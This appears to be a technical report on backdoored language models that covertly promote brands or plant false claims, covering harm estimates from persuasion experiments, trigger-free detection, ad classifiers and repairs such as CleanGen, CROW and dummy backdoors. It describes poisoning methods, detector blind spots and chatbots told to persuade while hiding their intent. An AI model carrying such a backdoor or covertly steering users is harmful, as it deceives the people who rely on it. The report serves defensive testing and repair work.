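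In the choice test, GPT-3.5-turbo received a real customer's purchase history with the last item removed. It then read the biased model's explanations of the removed item and of the target, and chose one of the two. It chose the target in 20% to 50% of cases, depending on the model and the category.

This result doesn't show that anyone changed their mind. The simulated shopper made no first choice, and the researchers assumed it would have chosen what the real customer bought. Choosing between the two products at random would have picked the target 50% of the time. The test also had no comparison group that read a clean model's explanations, so the bias may have had a large effect or none.

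A separate test did include the clean model. The simulated shoppers ranked ten products by how persuasive the explanations were, and the researchers averaged 1/rank for the target. Clean models scored 0.22 to 0.32, close to the 0.29 expected from a random order, while biased models scored 0.82 to 0.92. Since any rank below first contributes at most 1/2, even a score of 0.82 means the target came first in at least 64% of rankings. This is a large effect on how persuasive a language model finds the explanations, but the test did not measure purchases.

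Ten human volunteers took part, but only to rate explanations on a three-point scale so that the researchers could choose a model as the judge. GPT-3.5-turbo agreed with the volunteers more closely than the other five models did, but it matched only about half of their ratings, averaged over the three points of the scale, compared with a third for random guessing.

Simulated users can also distort results. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found that the model it tested used manipulative language more often in synthetic conversations than in conversations with people. The 50% figure therefore shouldn't go into a harm estimate. An earlier user study, *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (2023), measured how often people who read biased explanations chose a less relevant item, which is a more suitable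 outcome.

### Sponsored products and real shoppers

The best recent evidence on product choice comes from two preregistered experiments with 2,012 people, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). The researchers asked regular e-book readers to choose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running one of five recent models.

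| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Participants identified the books they thought the chatbot was promoting, and detection accuracy is the share of those books that were sponsored. Those who noticed no bias scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. Only 22.3% reported any bias when the chatbot persuaded openly, and 14.6% when it hid its intent.

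Salvi and colleagues conclude that labels did not significantly reduce persuasion. The drop was 5.7 points, with a 95% interval from roughly a 13-point fall to a 1-point rise, so labels may have reduced persuasion somewhat. The labelled and unlabelled groups were also in separate studies about two weeks apart, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single randomised study.

Noticing the steering doesn't reliably protect people either. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 steered people towards one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. An estimated 36% would have switched if the chatbot had pushed the other product, and the effect remained significant among the 61% who noticed the steering. The 36% compares two opposite slants, so it overstates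 the effect of one. If both directions work equally well, the shift from a neutral assistant would be about 18 percentage points.

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) reports an experiment with 179 people in which 49% noticed no advertising in a chatbot's answers, even when the answers included a disclosure. The disclosure made participants trust the chatbot less, but few clicked on it.

Effects outside the laboratory look much smaller. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) matched volunteers' browsing records with their conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. When an assistant recommended a brand to people who had shown no recent interest in it, 7.2% searched for the brand in the following week, compared with 2.9% in earlier weeks. The share who visited a retailer's page for the brand rose from 0.8% to 1.8%. A neutral mention raised that share by only 0.3 percentage points.

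Iannelli and Ai work for Scrunch AI, a company that sells this kind of analysis, and they don't publish the number of users. They also didn't observe purchases and can't rule out that something else in the same session caused the user's interest. The difference was 1 point here, compared with 34 points in the book experiment (61.2% against 26.8%), partly because everyone in the book experiment had to choose a book, while many people who ask a chatbot about a product aren't about to buy one. Customers using a shop's chatbot probably fall somewhere in between.

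A randomised field trial, *Selling in the Wild* (2026), found that a commercial sales agent raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% across 85 shopping sites, compared with no agent. That increase includes sales from helping people find what they wanted, so it doesn't measure the share of visitors who switch brands.

### Belief in false answers

Chatbots can also increase people's belief in false claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot then argued for or against it. When the chatbot argued for the theory, belief rose by 13.6 points on a scale from 0 to 100 with a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, and by 11.9 points with the standard version. Among newer models, the rise was 23.2 points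 for Claude Opus 4.6, 20.9 for Grok 4 and 16.1 for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to argue for the theory or argued against it, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

The 13.6-point figure is an average rise, not the share of people who changed their minds. Only 7% of people in that experiment moved by 40 points or more. The experiment also had no control group without a relevant conversation, because earlier studies using the same method had found almost no change in such groups.

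Participants rated the misleading chatbot as no more biased than the one that argued against the theory, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. A second conversation that rebutted the false claims lowered belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. Unlike the researchers, though, an operator who hasn't found the backdoor doesn't know whom to correct.

Changed beliefs may not lead to changed behaviour. In Akbulut and colleagues' health experiments, participants chose between two invented food supplements, one more effective and one with less risk of side effects. When instructed to use manipulative tactics, Gemini 3 Pro reversed more people's preferences than a set of information cards did. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement or agreed to consult a health adviser. The cards were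 slanted too, so the experiment measures what the conversation added, not the whole effect of slanted advice. In the financial experiments, the chatbot did change how many people put money at stake. Most outcomes also differed between India and both the UK and the US, so a tester can't assume that a value of c from one country holds in another.

Users might catch a false claim by checking it, but few check everything. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users. Only 14 said they always verified answers, while 39 said they never did. In their experiment with 5,151 people, participants were more sceptical of medical answers, whatever confidence or source labels the answers carried. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right answer when the chatbot was wrong.

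Some people follow advice they distrust. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a small study of computer security settings, people completed 16 of 30 tasks using a chatbot's wrong advice. Most of those who used this chatbot recognised that its advice to disable the screen lock was wrong.

### A worked estimate for earbuds

The table applies the formula to one month of the shop's assistant. The last column shows how the total changes when one input varies across its range while the others stay at their central values.

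| Input | Central value | Range | Basis | Monthly loss over the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, N | 1,000,000 | Fixed | Assumed; a real shop would know it | £1,960 |
| Share with the trigger, q | 0.5% | 0.3% to 0.8% | Assumed | £1,176 to £3,136 |
| Excess rate, d | 56 points | 40 to 72 | Assumed, from the invented test of 50 prompts | £1,400 to £2,520 |
| Share who switch, c | 14% | 1% to 34% | Sourced: centre and top from Salvi and colleagues, bottom from Iannelli and Ai | £140 to £4,760 |
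| Loss per switch, ℓ | £5 | £2 to £10 | Assumed | £784 to £3,920 |

The central value of c is the difference between the chatbot that hid its persuasion and the one that used neutral descriptions. The estimate also assumes that each query is a separate purchase decision. It gives

1,000,000 × 0.005 × 0.56 × 0.14 × £5 = £1,960 a month,

from 2,800 changed answers and 392 changed purchases.

The share who switch dominates the uncertainty. If r is the top of an input's range divided by the bottom, and the inputs vary independently, then each input's share of the uncertainty is roughly

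(ln r)² / Σ(ln r)².

This gives 76% for c, 16% for ℓ, 6% for q and 2% for d. The formula treats each range as a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale. On the same assumptions, the 95% interval for the total runs from about £90 to £5,200 a month. A modest experiment on real customers could narrow this interval a lot, while testing the model with thousands more prompts would barely narrow it. But the ranking depends on the range assumed for the loss, and ℓ would overtake c if it could be anywhere from £1 to £50.

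The book experiment offers only weak guidance on ℓ. Participants could swap their book for $1, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between conditions. Steered readers therefore seemed to value their books about as much as anyone else did. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others, whereas an attacker may be promoting a product that can't compete on merit.

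### A worked estimate for a health claim

Suppose a backdoored assistant tells people who ask about blood pressure that a certain supplement makes their medicine unnecessary. Here the loss is the chance that stopping the medicine causes a serious medical event within a year. All numbers in this example are assumed.

| Input | Central value | Range | Serious events a year over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
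| Health queries a year, N | 12,000,000 | Fixed | 2.2 |
| Share with the trigger, q | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.2% | 1.1 to 4.3 |
| Excess rate, d | 90 points | 80 to 97 | 1.9 to 2.3 |
| Share who stop their medicine, c | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 0.2 to 22 |
| Chance of a serious event, ℓ | 2% | 0.5% to 5% | 0.5 to 5.4 |

The central estimate is 108 people stopping their medicine and about two serious events a year. Again, c accounts for about three quarters of the uncertainty. The range for c is wide because none of the experiments measured whether people abandon a treatment on a chatbot's advice. The belief shifts that Costello and colleagues measured can't substitute for that measurement, since someone can become more doubtful about a medicine and keep taking it. A tester should ask a doctor who knows the condition to estimate ℓ.

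### Harms outside the sum

Multiplying averages doesn't show the effect of a backdoor pushing everyone the same way. Suppose the false claim about deposit guarantees leads 500 people to put €5,000 each into firm B, which has a 2% chance of failing and repaying nothing. The expected loss is €50,000. If the 500 people had chosen 500 different firms with the same risk, the expected loss would be the same, but typically about ten of them would lose their money. With firm B, either nobody loses anything or all 500 lose their money, €2.5 million in total. A report should therefore give the worst plausible loss as well as the expected one.

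Biased recommendations can take sales from rival brands even when customers are no worse off. If the 392 customers in the earbuds example would each have spent £60 on a rival brand, the rivals lose £23,520 of revenue a month, twelve times the customers' loss. Most of this is a transfer to brand A, so adding it to the customers' loss would overstate the cost to society. It should be reported separately, partly because it shows what the attack is worth to the company behind it. Microsoft's findings about promotional prompts suggest that some companies would want such a transfer.

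People who find out about the manipulation may also stop trusting good advice. After Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions, compared with 1.2 points in the search condition. Several of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed reacted strongly to the idea of a confident answer that proved wrong, and one said he would probably not use AI again. Lower trust helps users when a chatbot is wrong, but it also makes them less likely to benefit when the chatbot is right. In *The Decision to Verify*, people who trusted the chatbot more did better on the questions it answered correctly.

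Users can pass a false claim on to people who never used the model, though perhaps less often than one might expect. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write social media posts and say whether they would share them. Chatbots that promoted a conspiracy theory raised participants' belief in it but had little effect on their willingness to share posts supporting it.

### From openly biased chatbots to backdoors

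None of these experiments measured what people decided after reading answers from a backdoored model. In most of them, the chatbot had instructions to persuade and could adapt its arguments over several turns. Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbot's tendency to hedge about rival books was the strongest predictor of a sponsored choice. A backdoor that only inserts a brand name may not make the model hedge about rival products, in which case its c would be lower.

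Other differences could instead make backdoors more harmful than prompts. Telling the model to use only accurate information cut the average belief shift in Costello and colleagues' study to 4.6 points, but that instruction might not restrain a model whose weights contain the falsehood. A backdoored model also may not refuse as GPT-5.2 did, because fine-tuning can change what a model refuses. Users can avoid some promotion that comes from a prompt. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), the best of four short user requests cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 on average across ten open models. That study didn't test backdoors, and asking for a table may not help if the model has learned to put brand A at the top of it.

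The results on labels transfer least well to backdoors, because operators can label sponsored answers only if they know about the sponsorship, and the operator of a backdoored model doesn't know there is anything to disclose. The figures for how many people notice bias may also be too high, because researchers asked participants whether they had seen any, which ordinary users are never asked.

Participants in the conspiracy experiments had picked theories they were unsure about, so people with firm views might change their minds less. But people might accept a false answer more readily about whether a guarantee covers firm B, because few have a prior opinion on it. How people choose a $7 book is also a poor guide to how they choose where to put their savings.

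A tester could measure c directly by randomly assigning people to read either the suspect model's or the clean model's answers to the same triggered questions, then having them make a choice with real money. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 27% to 41%, as with the covert chatbot, would require about 180 people per group. For a rise from 0.8% to 1.8%, as with the retailer visits, it would require about 2,000 per group. An experiment on a false health claim would need to use an invented product and correct the claim afterwards, so that nobody leaves believing it.

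## Testing a model whose trigger is unknown, and checking a repair

Someone who has just downloaded a model usually doesn't know what might trigger a backdoor in it. The trigger could be any word, topic or language, and the target could be any brand or claim. Reading randomly chosen answers takes too long if the trigger is rare. But if a backdoor promotes a brand, that brand has to appear more often in the model's answers than in a clean model's, and a tester can look for the excess without knowing the trigger.

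### Comparing answers across many topics

The most direct search is to ask the suspect model and a reference model about many topics and see where their answers differ. The best reference is a clean model, followed by a trusted copy of the same base model. Models from other companies are poor references for recommendations because their ordinary preferences can differ as much as they did on vaccines in Yang and colleagues' study.

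Suppose a tester writes 20 requests for advice in each of 200 product categories. If the clean model names brand A in 34% of answers about earbuds and the suspect model names it in 90%, 20 requests are almost certain to show a difference at the usual 5% significance level. But about ten of the other categories will also show a difference by chance, and more if the tester compares several brands in each. To filter out these false alarms, the tester can write 50 new requests for every category that stood out and count only the brand that stood out there. Only about one in twenty false alarms should show a difference again.

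This search often misses small effects. A backdoor that raised brand A's rate from 34% to 54% would have only about a one-in-four chance of passing the first round.

Planted false claims are harder to search for because the tester has to ask about the right subject. Two hundred financial firms in ten languages make 2,000 combinations, and only one would trigger the false claim about firm B's deposit guarantee. The tester can use the threat scenario to start with the firms that would gain most from a falsehood. Models from other companies are also more useful as references for facts than for brands. If five of them answer that the guarantee doesn't cover firm B and the tested model answers that it does, the tested model's answer is worth checking.

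A tester can't list every possible fixed string, but may not need the exact one. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests that contained a long random string. It answered 84% of requests with the string and 5% without it. It also answered 33% of those that contained "BadMagic", a word not used in its training. The word alone doesn't explain this, because two other versions of the model, with backdoors that responded to a writing style or a sentence structure, answered only 9% and 5% of the requests with "BadMagic". The effect was smaller in Mistral, which answered 12% of requests with the word and 4% without it. Trying a few dozen nonsense strings takes little effort and can sometimes help reveal a backdoor, though a backdoor for a brand might respond to a narrower range of strings.

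A company that already runs the model can find better test prompts in its logs, because users supply the triggers. It can group logged questions by topic, run a sample through the reference model, and compare how often each brand appears in the two models' answers. A jump in one brand's share of mentions on the day of a model update is another reason to investigate.

### Detecting advertisements in single answers

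A detector that reads one answer at a time needs neither a trigger nor a reference model. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) tested seven classifiers on answers from AI search services such as Perplexity and Microsoft Copilot. The test set had 4,316 answers without an advertisement and 1,904 into which a language model had inserted one.

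The classifiers were trained on advertisements written by older models such as GPT-4o. The researchers imitated advertisers who change their methods by having newer models, including GPT-5-mini and Llama 4, write advertisements for the same products in varied styles. A covert advertisement might mention the product as one option among several, while a rational one gives reasons such as a low price. The table shows the share of advertisements detected by MiniLM, a small classifier that reads pairs of sentences, and by the best of the seven classifiers, a version of ModernBERT that labels every token.

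| Advertisements | MiniLM | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Older models, original instructions | 93.8% | 99.8% |
| Newer models, original instructions | 87.1% | 99.8% |
| Older models, covert and emotional | 79.9% | 99.6% |
| Newer models, covert and emotional | 71.2% | 98.8% |
| Newer models, covert and rational | 62.7% | 98.9% |
| False alarms on answers without advertising | 1.0% | 0.2% |

MiniLM's drop from 94% to 71% reflects two changes. The covert, emotional style had the larger effect, lowering the figure by about 14 points alone, while newer models alone lowered it by about 7.

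Even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can raise many false flags when few answers contain advertising. Almost a third of the test answers contained it, but the share in real use could be far smaller. Suppose a million answers include 4,750 slanted ones. With a detection rate of 71% and a false-alarm rate of 1.0%, MiniLM would flag about 3,400 of them along with 10,100 unslanted answers, so only one flag in four would be correct. For ModernBERT, about two in three would be correct. The false-alarm rates for both models are calculated from the published precision and the size of the test set.

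Counting the flags by brand should help, because false alarms would probably be spread over many brands, while flags caused by a backdoor would be concentrated on one. ModernBERT can also mark the product and the advertiser, though less reliably. It exactly located 82% of the labelled parts in familiar advertisements and 69% in covert, rational ones from newer models.

These results probably overstate how well a detector would find a backdoor. As Heineking and colleagues point out, the advertisements were inserted into existing answers about something else. A backdoored shopping assistant writes the whole answer itself. It may recommend brand A in the same words that a clean model would use for brand B, leaving nothing for a detector of promotional language to find. Such a detector would also miss a false statement about deposit guarantees.

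### Searching the training data and the model's internal activity

A developer who distrusts a contractor can search the training examples before training on them. Reading them one by one doesn't work well when the trigger is a natural phrase. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether triggered prompts looked suspicious. It flagged nearly all the prompts containing "BadMagic", 40% to 70% of those from two subtler attacks, and only 5% to 8% from the team's own method, AutoBackdoor.

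They call this a critical blind spot in detectors, but the judge read only the prompts, not the answers that contained the bias, and a question about popular fast food options is ordinary. They also give no false-alarm rate for clean prompts, so even the 5% to 8% may be false alarms. ONION, an older method that Das and colleagues describe, looks for words that make a text improbable, so it should also have difficulty detecting "fast food".

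Counting words across the whole dataset is more promising. In the largest fast food set that Li and colleagues built, 200 of the 1,200 training pairs were poisoned, and each poisoned answer named McDonald's, so a word count would have found the name in at least one answer in six.

In the earbuds scenario, 100 poisoned pairs are easy to overlook among 50,000, so the shop has to count brand mentions separately for each topic and supplier. Suppose 400 of the pairs are about earbuds. If one contractor names brand A in 117 of 150 answers (78%) and the others name it in 85 of 250 (34%), the shop should ask that contractor why. A slanted opinion has no single word to count, so the developer would need a model judge to score the answers on each topic. Neither method can reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model.

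Most methods that examine a model's internal activity still need the trigger. The truth probe that Slocum and colleagues used can classify a statement about firm B only if the tester has thought to ask about firm B, and to ask in Portuguese if the backdoor depends on that language. Measuring a trigger's effect inside the model requires running the same prompt with and without the trigger.

Any of these searches is less reliable against an attacker who expected it, so finding nothing reduces the suspicion without removing it.

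### Four ways to repair a model

If a search finds a backdoor, the best remedy may be to discard the model. The shop can delete the contractor's examples and fine-tune the base model again. Repair is mainly for people who can't retrain, such as users of a downloaded assistant whose publisher never released the fine-tuning data.

Further fine-tuning on trusted examples is meant to overwrite the backdoor. But if none of the examples contains the trigger, the model can fit them perfectly without changing its triggered answers.

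Pruning sets the least important weights to zero. This could remove a backdoor that depends on weights the model hardly uses for ordinary text.

CleanGen works while the model generates text, without changing its weights. It compares the probability that the suspect model gives each token with the probability from a trusted reference model. If the suspect model's probability is many times higher, CleanGen replaces the token with one from the reference model.

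CROW relies on the finding that a model's internal activity changes fairly smoothly from one processing layer to the next when the input is clean, but more erratically when the input contains a trigger. It fine-tunes the model to keep these changes smooth, including on slightly disturbed inputs.

The target for all four is the clean model's rate. A clean shopping assistant recommends brand A to 34% of the customers who ask about earbuds, and a repaired one that never recommended it would have a new bias, against brand A. A fair measure of a repair is the share of the excess that it removes:

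(rate before − rate after)/(rate before − clean rate).

Li and colleagues tried all four on LLaMA-3.1-8B with 200 poisoned pairs. The table gives the attack success rates for AutoBackdoor and the share of the excess removed. The excess is the amount above their clean rate of 33.4% for fast food, and above an assumed rate of zero for the false claim that McDonald's is an AI company.

| Repair | Names McDonald's for fast food | Excess removed | Names McDonald's as an AI company | Excess removed |
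|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | | 98.3% | |
| Fine-tuning | 73.5% | 36% | 68.8% | 30% |
| Pruning | 71.4% | 40% | 78.5% | 20% |
| CleanGen | 75.5% | 33% | 90.2% | 8% |
| CROW | 89.8% | 10% | 93.1% | 5% |

None of the repairs removed even half of the excess. Their ranking is less certain, because a rate of 73.5% from 50 prompts has a 95% interval of about 60% to 84%. For fast food, the test can't rank fine-tuning, pruning and CleanGen.

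Li and colleagues also conclude that AutoBackdoor's backdoors are harder to remove than those from four older attacks. The rates for CROW support this conclusion on both harms, but the rates for fine-tuning don't. With fine-tuning, AutoBackdoor's rate for fast food is 73.5%, within the older attacks' range of 70.5% to 78.7%, and its rate for the false claim is 68.8%, the lowest of the five attacks.

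The fine-tuning repair used only 200 general examples, which probably had little to do with restaurants or AI companies. Li and colleagues repaired their paper-reviewing model with new, clean reviews, and the share of strong accepts fell from 56% to zero. They suggest that backdoors in complex tasks are fragile, but the choice of repair data could explain the result just as well, since Yan and colleagues had already found that ordinary material on the target topic weakens a slant. If so, fine-tuning can be a good repair, but only once the tester knows the topic.

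### Why two studies of repair disagree

Das and colleagues are more optimistic. They conclude that CROW and CleanGen can both mitigate backdoors that slant opinions, though this reduces the model's general ability or requires more computing. The table gives their results for negative slant in Llama-2-7b-chat, on a negativity scale where the clean model scored 0.13. The last column gives the model's score on the MMLU exam after CROW. The clean model scored 0.46 on that exam, and guessing would give 0.25.

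| Attack | Before repair | After CleanGen | After CROW | MMLU after CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues' method | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Preference training | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Composite trigger | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| EmbedX, a fixed-string attack | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.38 |

The two studies disagree less about CROW than their conclusions suggest. CROW had almost no effect on the strongest attack here, just as it had little effect on AutoBackdoor. In a variant of Yan and colleagues' method that places the hostile text after an ordinary answer, CROW lowered the average score for abortion from 0.49 to 0.21 but raised it for Joe Biden from 0.49 to 0.58. An average over topics can therefore make a repair look merely ineffective when it has made one topic worse.

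Where CROW did lower the negativity, the model often lost much of its general ability. In the model backdoored by ordinary fine-tuning, CROW brought negativity down to the clean model's level, but the MMLU score dropped from 0.43 to 0.32, where guessing would score 0.25. The paper gives no score for a clean model after CROW, so it's unclear how much of this loss the procedure would cause by itself. CROW also sometimes left models with a positive backdoor more negative than the clean model, which Das and colleagues call over-correction.

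The real disagreement between the results is over CleanGen. In the opinion tests, it brought every attack back to about the clean level, with MMLU scores of 0.44 to 0.48. In the AutoBackdoor tests, most of the effect remained. The opinion paper's printed averages for two of the attacks are about 0.24, which must be an error because every individual score is far higher.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. An answer about fast food counts as a successful attack if it mentions McDonald's at all, so a repair has to block every mention in that answer to change the result. An average negativity score, by contrast, falls a little with each hostile phrase removed.

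Brand names are also a hard case for CleanGen, because a famous brand can be a likely word even in the reference model's answer. Li and colleagues set CleanGen to intervene when a token's suspicion score reached 20, roughly when the suspect model gave the token 20 times the probability that the reference model did. If the reference model would name McDonald's a third of the time at some point in an answer, the suspect model's probability can be at most three times as high, so CleanGen would let the name through.

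That can't explain the false claim. A trusted model should assign "McDonald's" a very low probability in a list of AI companies, yet the attack's success rate was still 90.2% after CleanGen. One possible cause is the choice of reference model, since a model with the same backdoor would not assign the name a low probability. This is a guess because Li and colleagues don't say which model they used.

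Das and colleagues used the original, unpoisoned model as the reference, which is the best case for CleanGen. But a user who has that model hardly needs CleanGen, because they could use the original instead. Since CleanGen keeps two models in memory at once, it is worth using only if fine-tuning has taught the suspect model something the reference lacks. But CleanGen may remove that too. For example, a shop's assistant that has learned the names of new products will give them far higher probabilities than the base model does, so CleanGen could replace them as if they were part of an attack, and an exam such as MMLU wouldn't show the loss.

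### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

Iwahana and colleagues propose a repair in which the defender plants a second backdoor, called a dummy backdoor. The defender then trains the model to ignore it, in the hope that this also disables the attacker's backdoor.

The method depends on the two backdoors working in similar ways inside the model. To check this, the researchers measured how a trigger t changes the activity h at layer ℓ, averaged over prompts x:

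TAC(t) = average of [h(x with t) − h(x)].

They then compared the directions of these changes for pairs of triggers, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type, such as two strings, and 0.6 to 0.8 for different types, such as a string and a writing style. All the backdoors made models answer harmful requests, and similar outputs could produce similar activity, so the researchers also tested optimised text that made the model give nearly the same harmful answers without a trigger. The changes caused by this text were less similar to those from either backdoor than the two backdoors' changes were to each other.

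The repair used 200 examples to plant the dummy and 200 to remove it. Across three models and three kinds of trigger, the attacker's success rate fell from 55–93% to 0–7%. On the Llama model, the success rate was still 24–88% after ordinary fine-tuning on refusals, 76–91% after CROW, and 71–92% after pruning. However, the researchers pruned only the small LoRA addition, about 0.15% of all the weights, so the pruning result is weak evidence about the heavier pruning in the AutoBackdoor tests.

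The dummy probably works better than ordinary fine-tuning because it gives the defender a trigger to train against. A backdoored model already refuses harmful requests when no trigger is present, so training on more of those refusals teaches it little.

The method requires the defender to know what the attacker wanted the model to do. When the dummy made the model insult the user and the hidden backdoor made it answer harmful requests, removing the dummy barely affected the hidden backdoor. The repair worked when both made the model open with the same fixed insult, "You are stupid". Iwahana and colleagues didn't test brands or planted facts, and it's unclear how similar the two targets must be, or whether removing a dummy that promotes an invented brand would weaken a backdoor for brand A. If the tester already knows that the target is brand A and the topic is earbuds, it's simpler to try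 training the model on balanced answers about earbuds.

Each result comes from a single run, with 99 test prompts in the harmful-request experiments and 200 in the insult experiment. Utility mostly held steady, but it fell from about 4.6 to 4.1 out of 10 in Mistral when the defender repaired a finished model, and from about 4.6 to 4.0 in the insult experiment.

### Accepting a repaired model

A repaired model should behave like the clean one, but finding no significant difference between them doesn't establish that it does. With 50 prompts per model and a true rate of 34% for both, the 95% interval for the difference is about 19 percentage points either way, so the test could miss a sizeable remaining backdoor effect.

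The tester should instead choose the largest difference they would tolerate, δ, and show that the true difference is smaller. If both models have the same rate p, an 80% chance of showing this at the 5% level takes about

n = 17p(1 − p)/δ²

prompts per model. For p = 34%, that is about 380 prompts for a margin of 10 points and 1,500 for 5 points. Comparing the models prompt by prompt usually takes fewer.

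The harm estimate can guide the choice of margin. Under the earlier assumptions about the shop, a 10-point excess would cost customers about £350 a month, compared with £1,960 before the repair. Even a one-point excess may be too much for a false claim about a medicine.

The clean model should go through the same repair where possible, because pruning or further training can change its brand preferences too. The checklist is for testers who already know the trigger.

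| Check | Accept the model if |
|---|---|
| Triggered prompts that played no part in the repair | The rate is within the chosen margin of the clean model's, above or below |
| Reworded, partial and moved triggers | Each group passes separately |
| Each topic or brand on its own | None has become worse behind a good average |
| Neighbouring topics and rival brands | The repair hasn't moved the bias somewhere else |
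| Quality of the triggered answers | They are coherent and useful, with no rise in refusals |
| General ability and the model's actual job | Both stay close to their level before the repair, including names and facts the model learned in fine-tuning |
| A new search for other triggers | Nothing new survives a second round with fresh prompts |
| The dummy trigger, if the repair used one | It no longer has any effect |
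| CleanGen, if the repair depends on it | It runs wherever the model does, since the weights still contain the backdoor |
| Later fine-tuning or compression | The model passes the same checks again afterwards |
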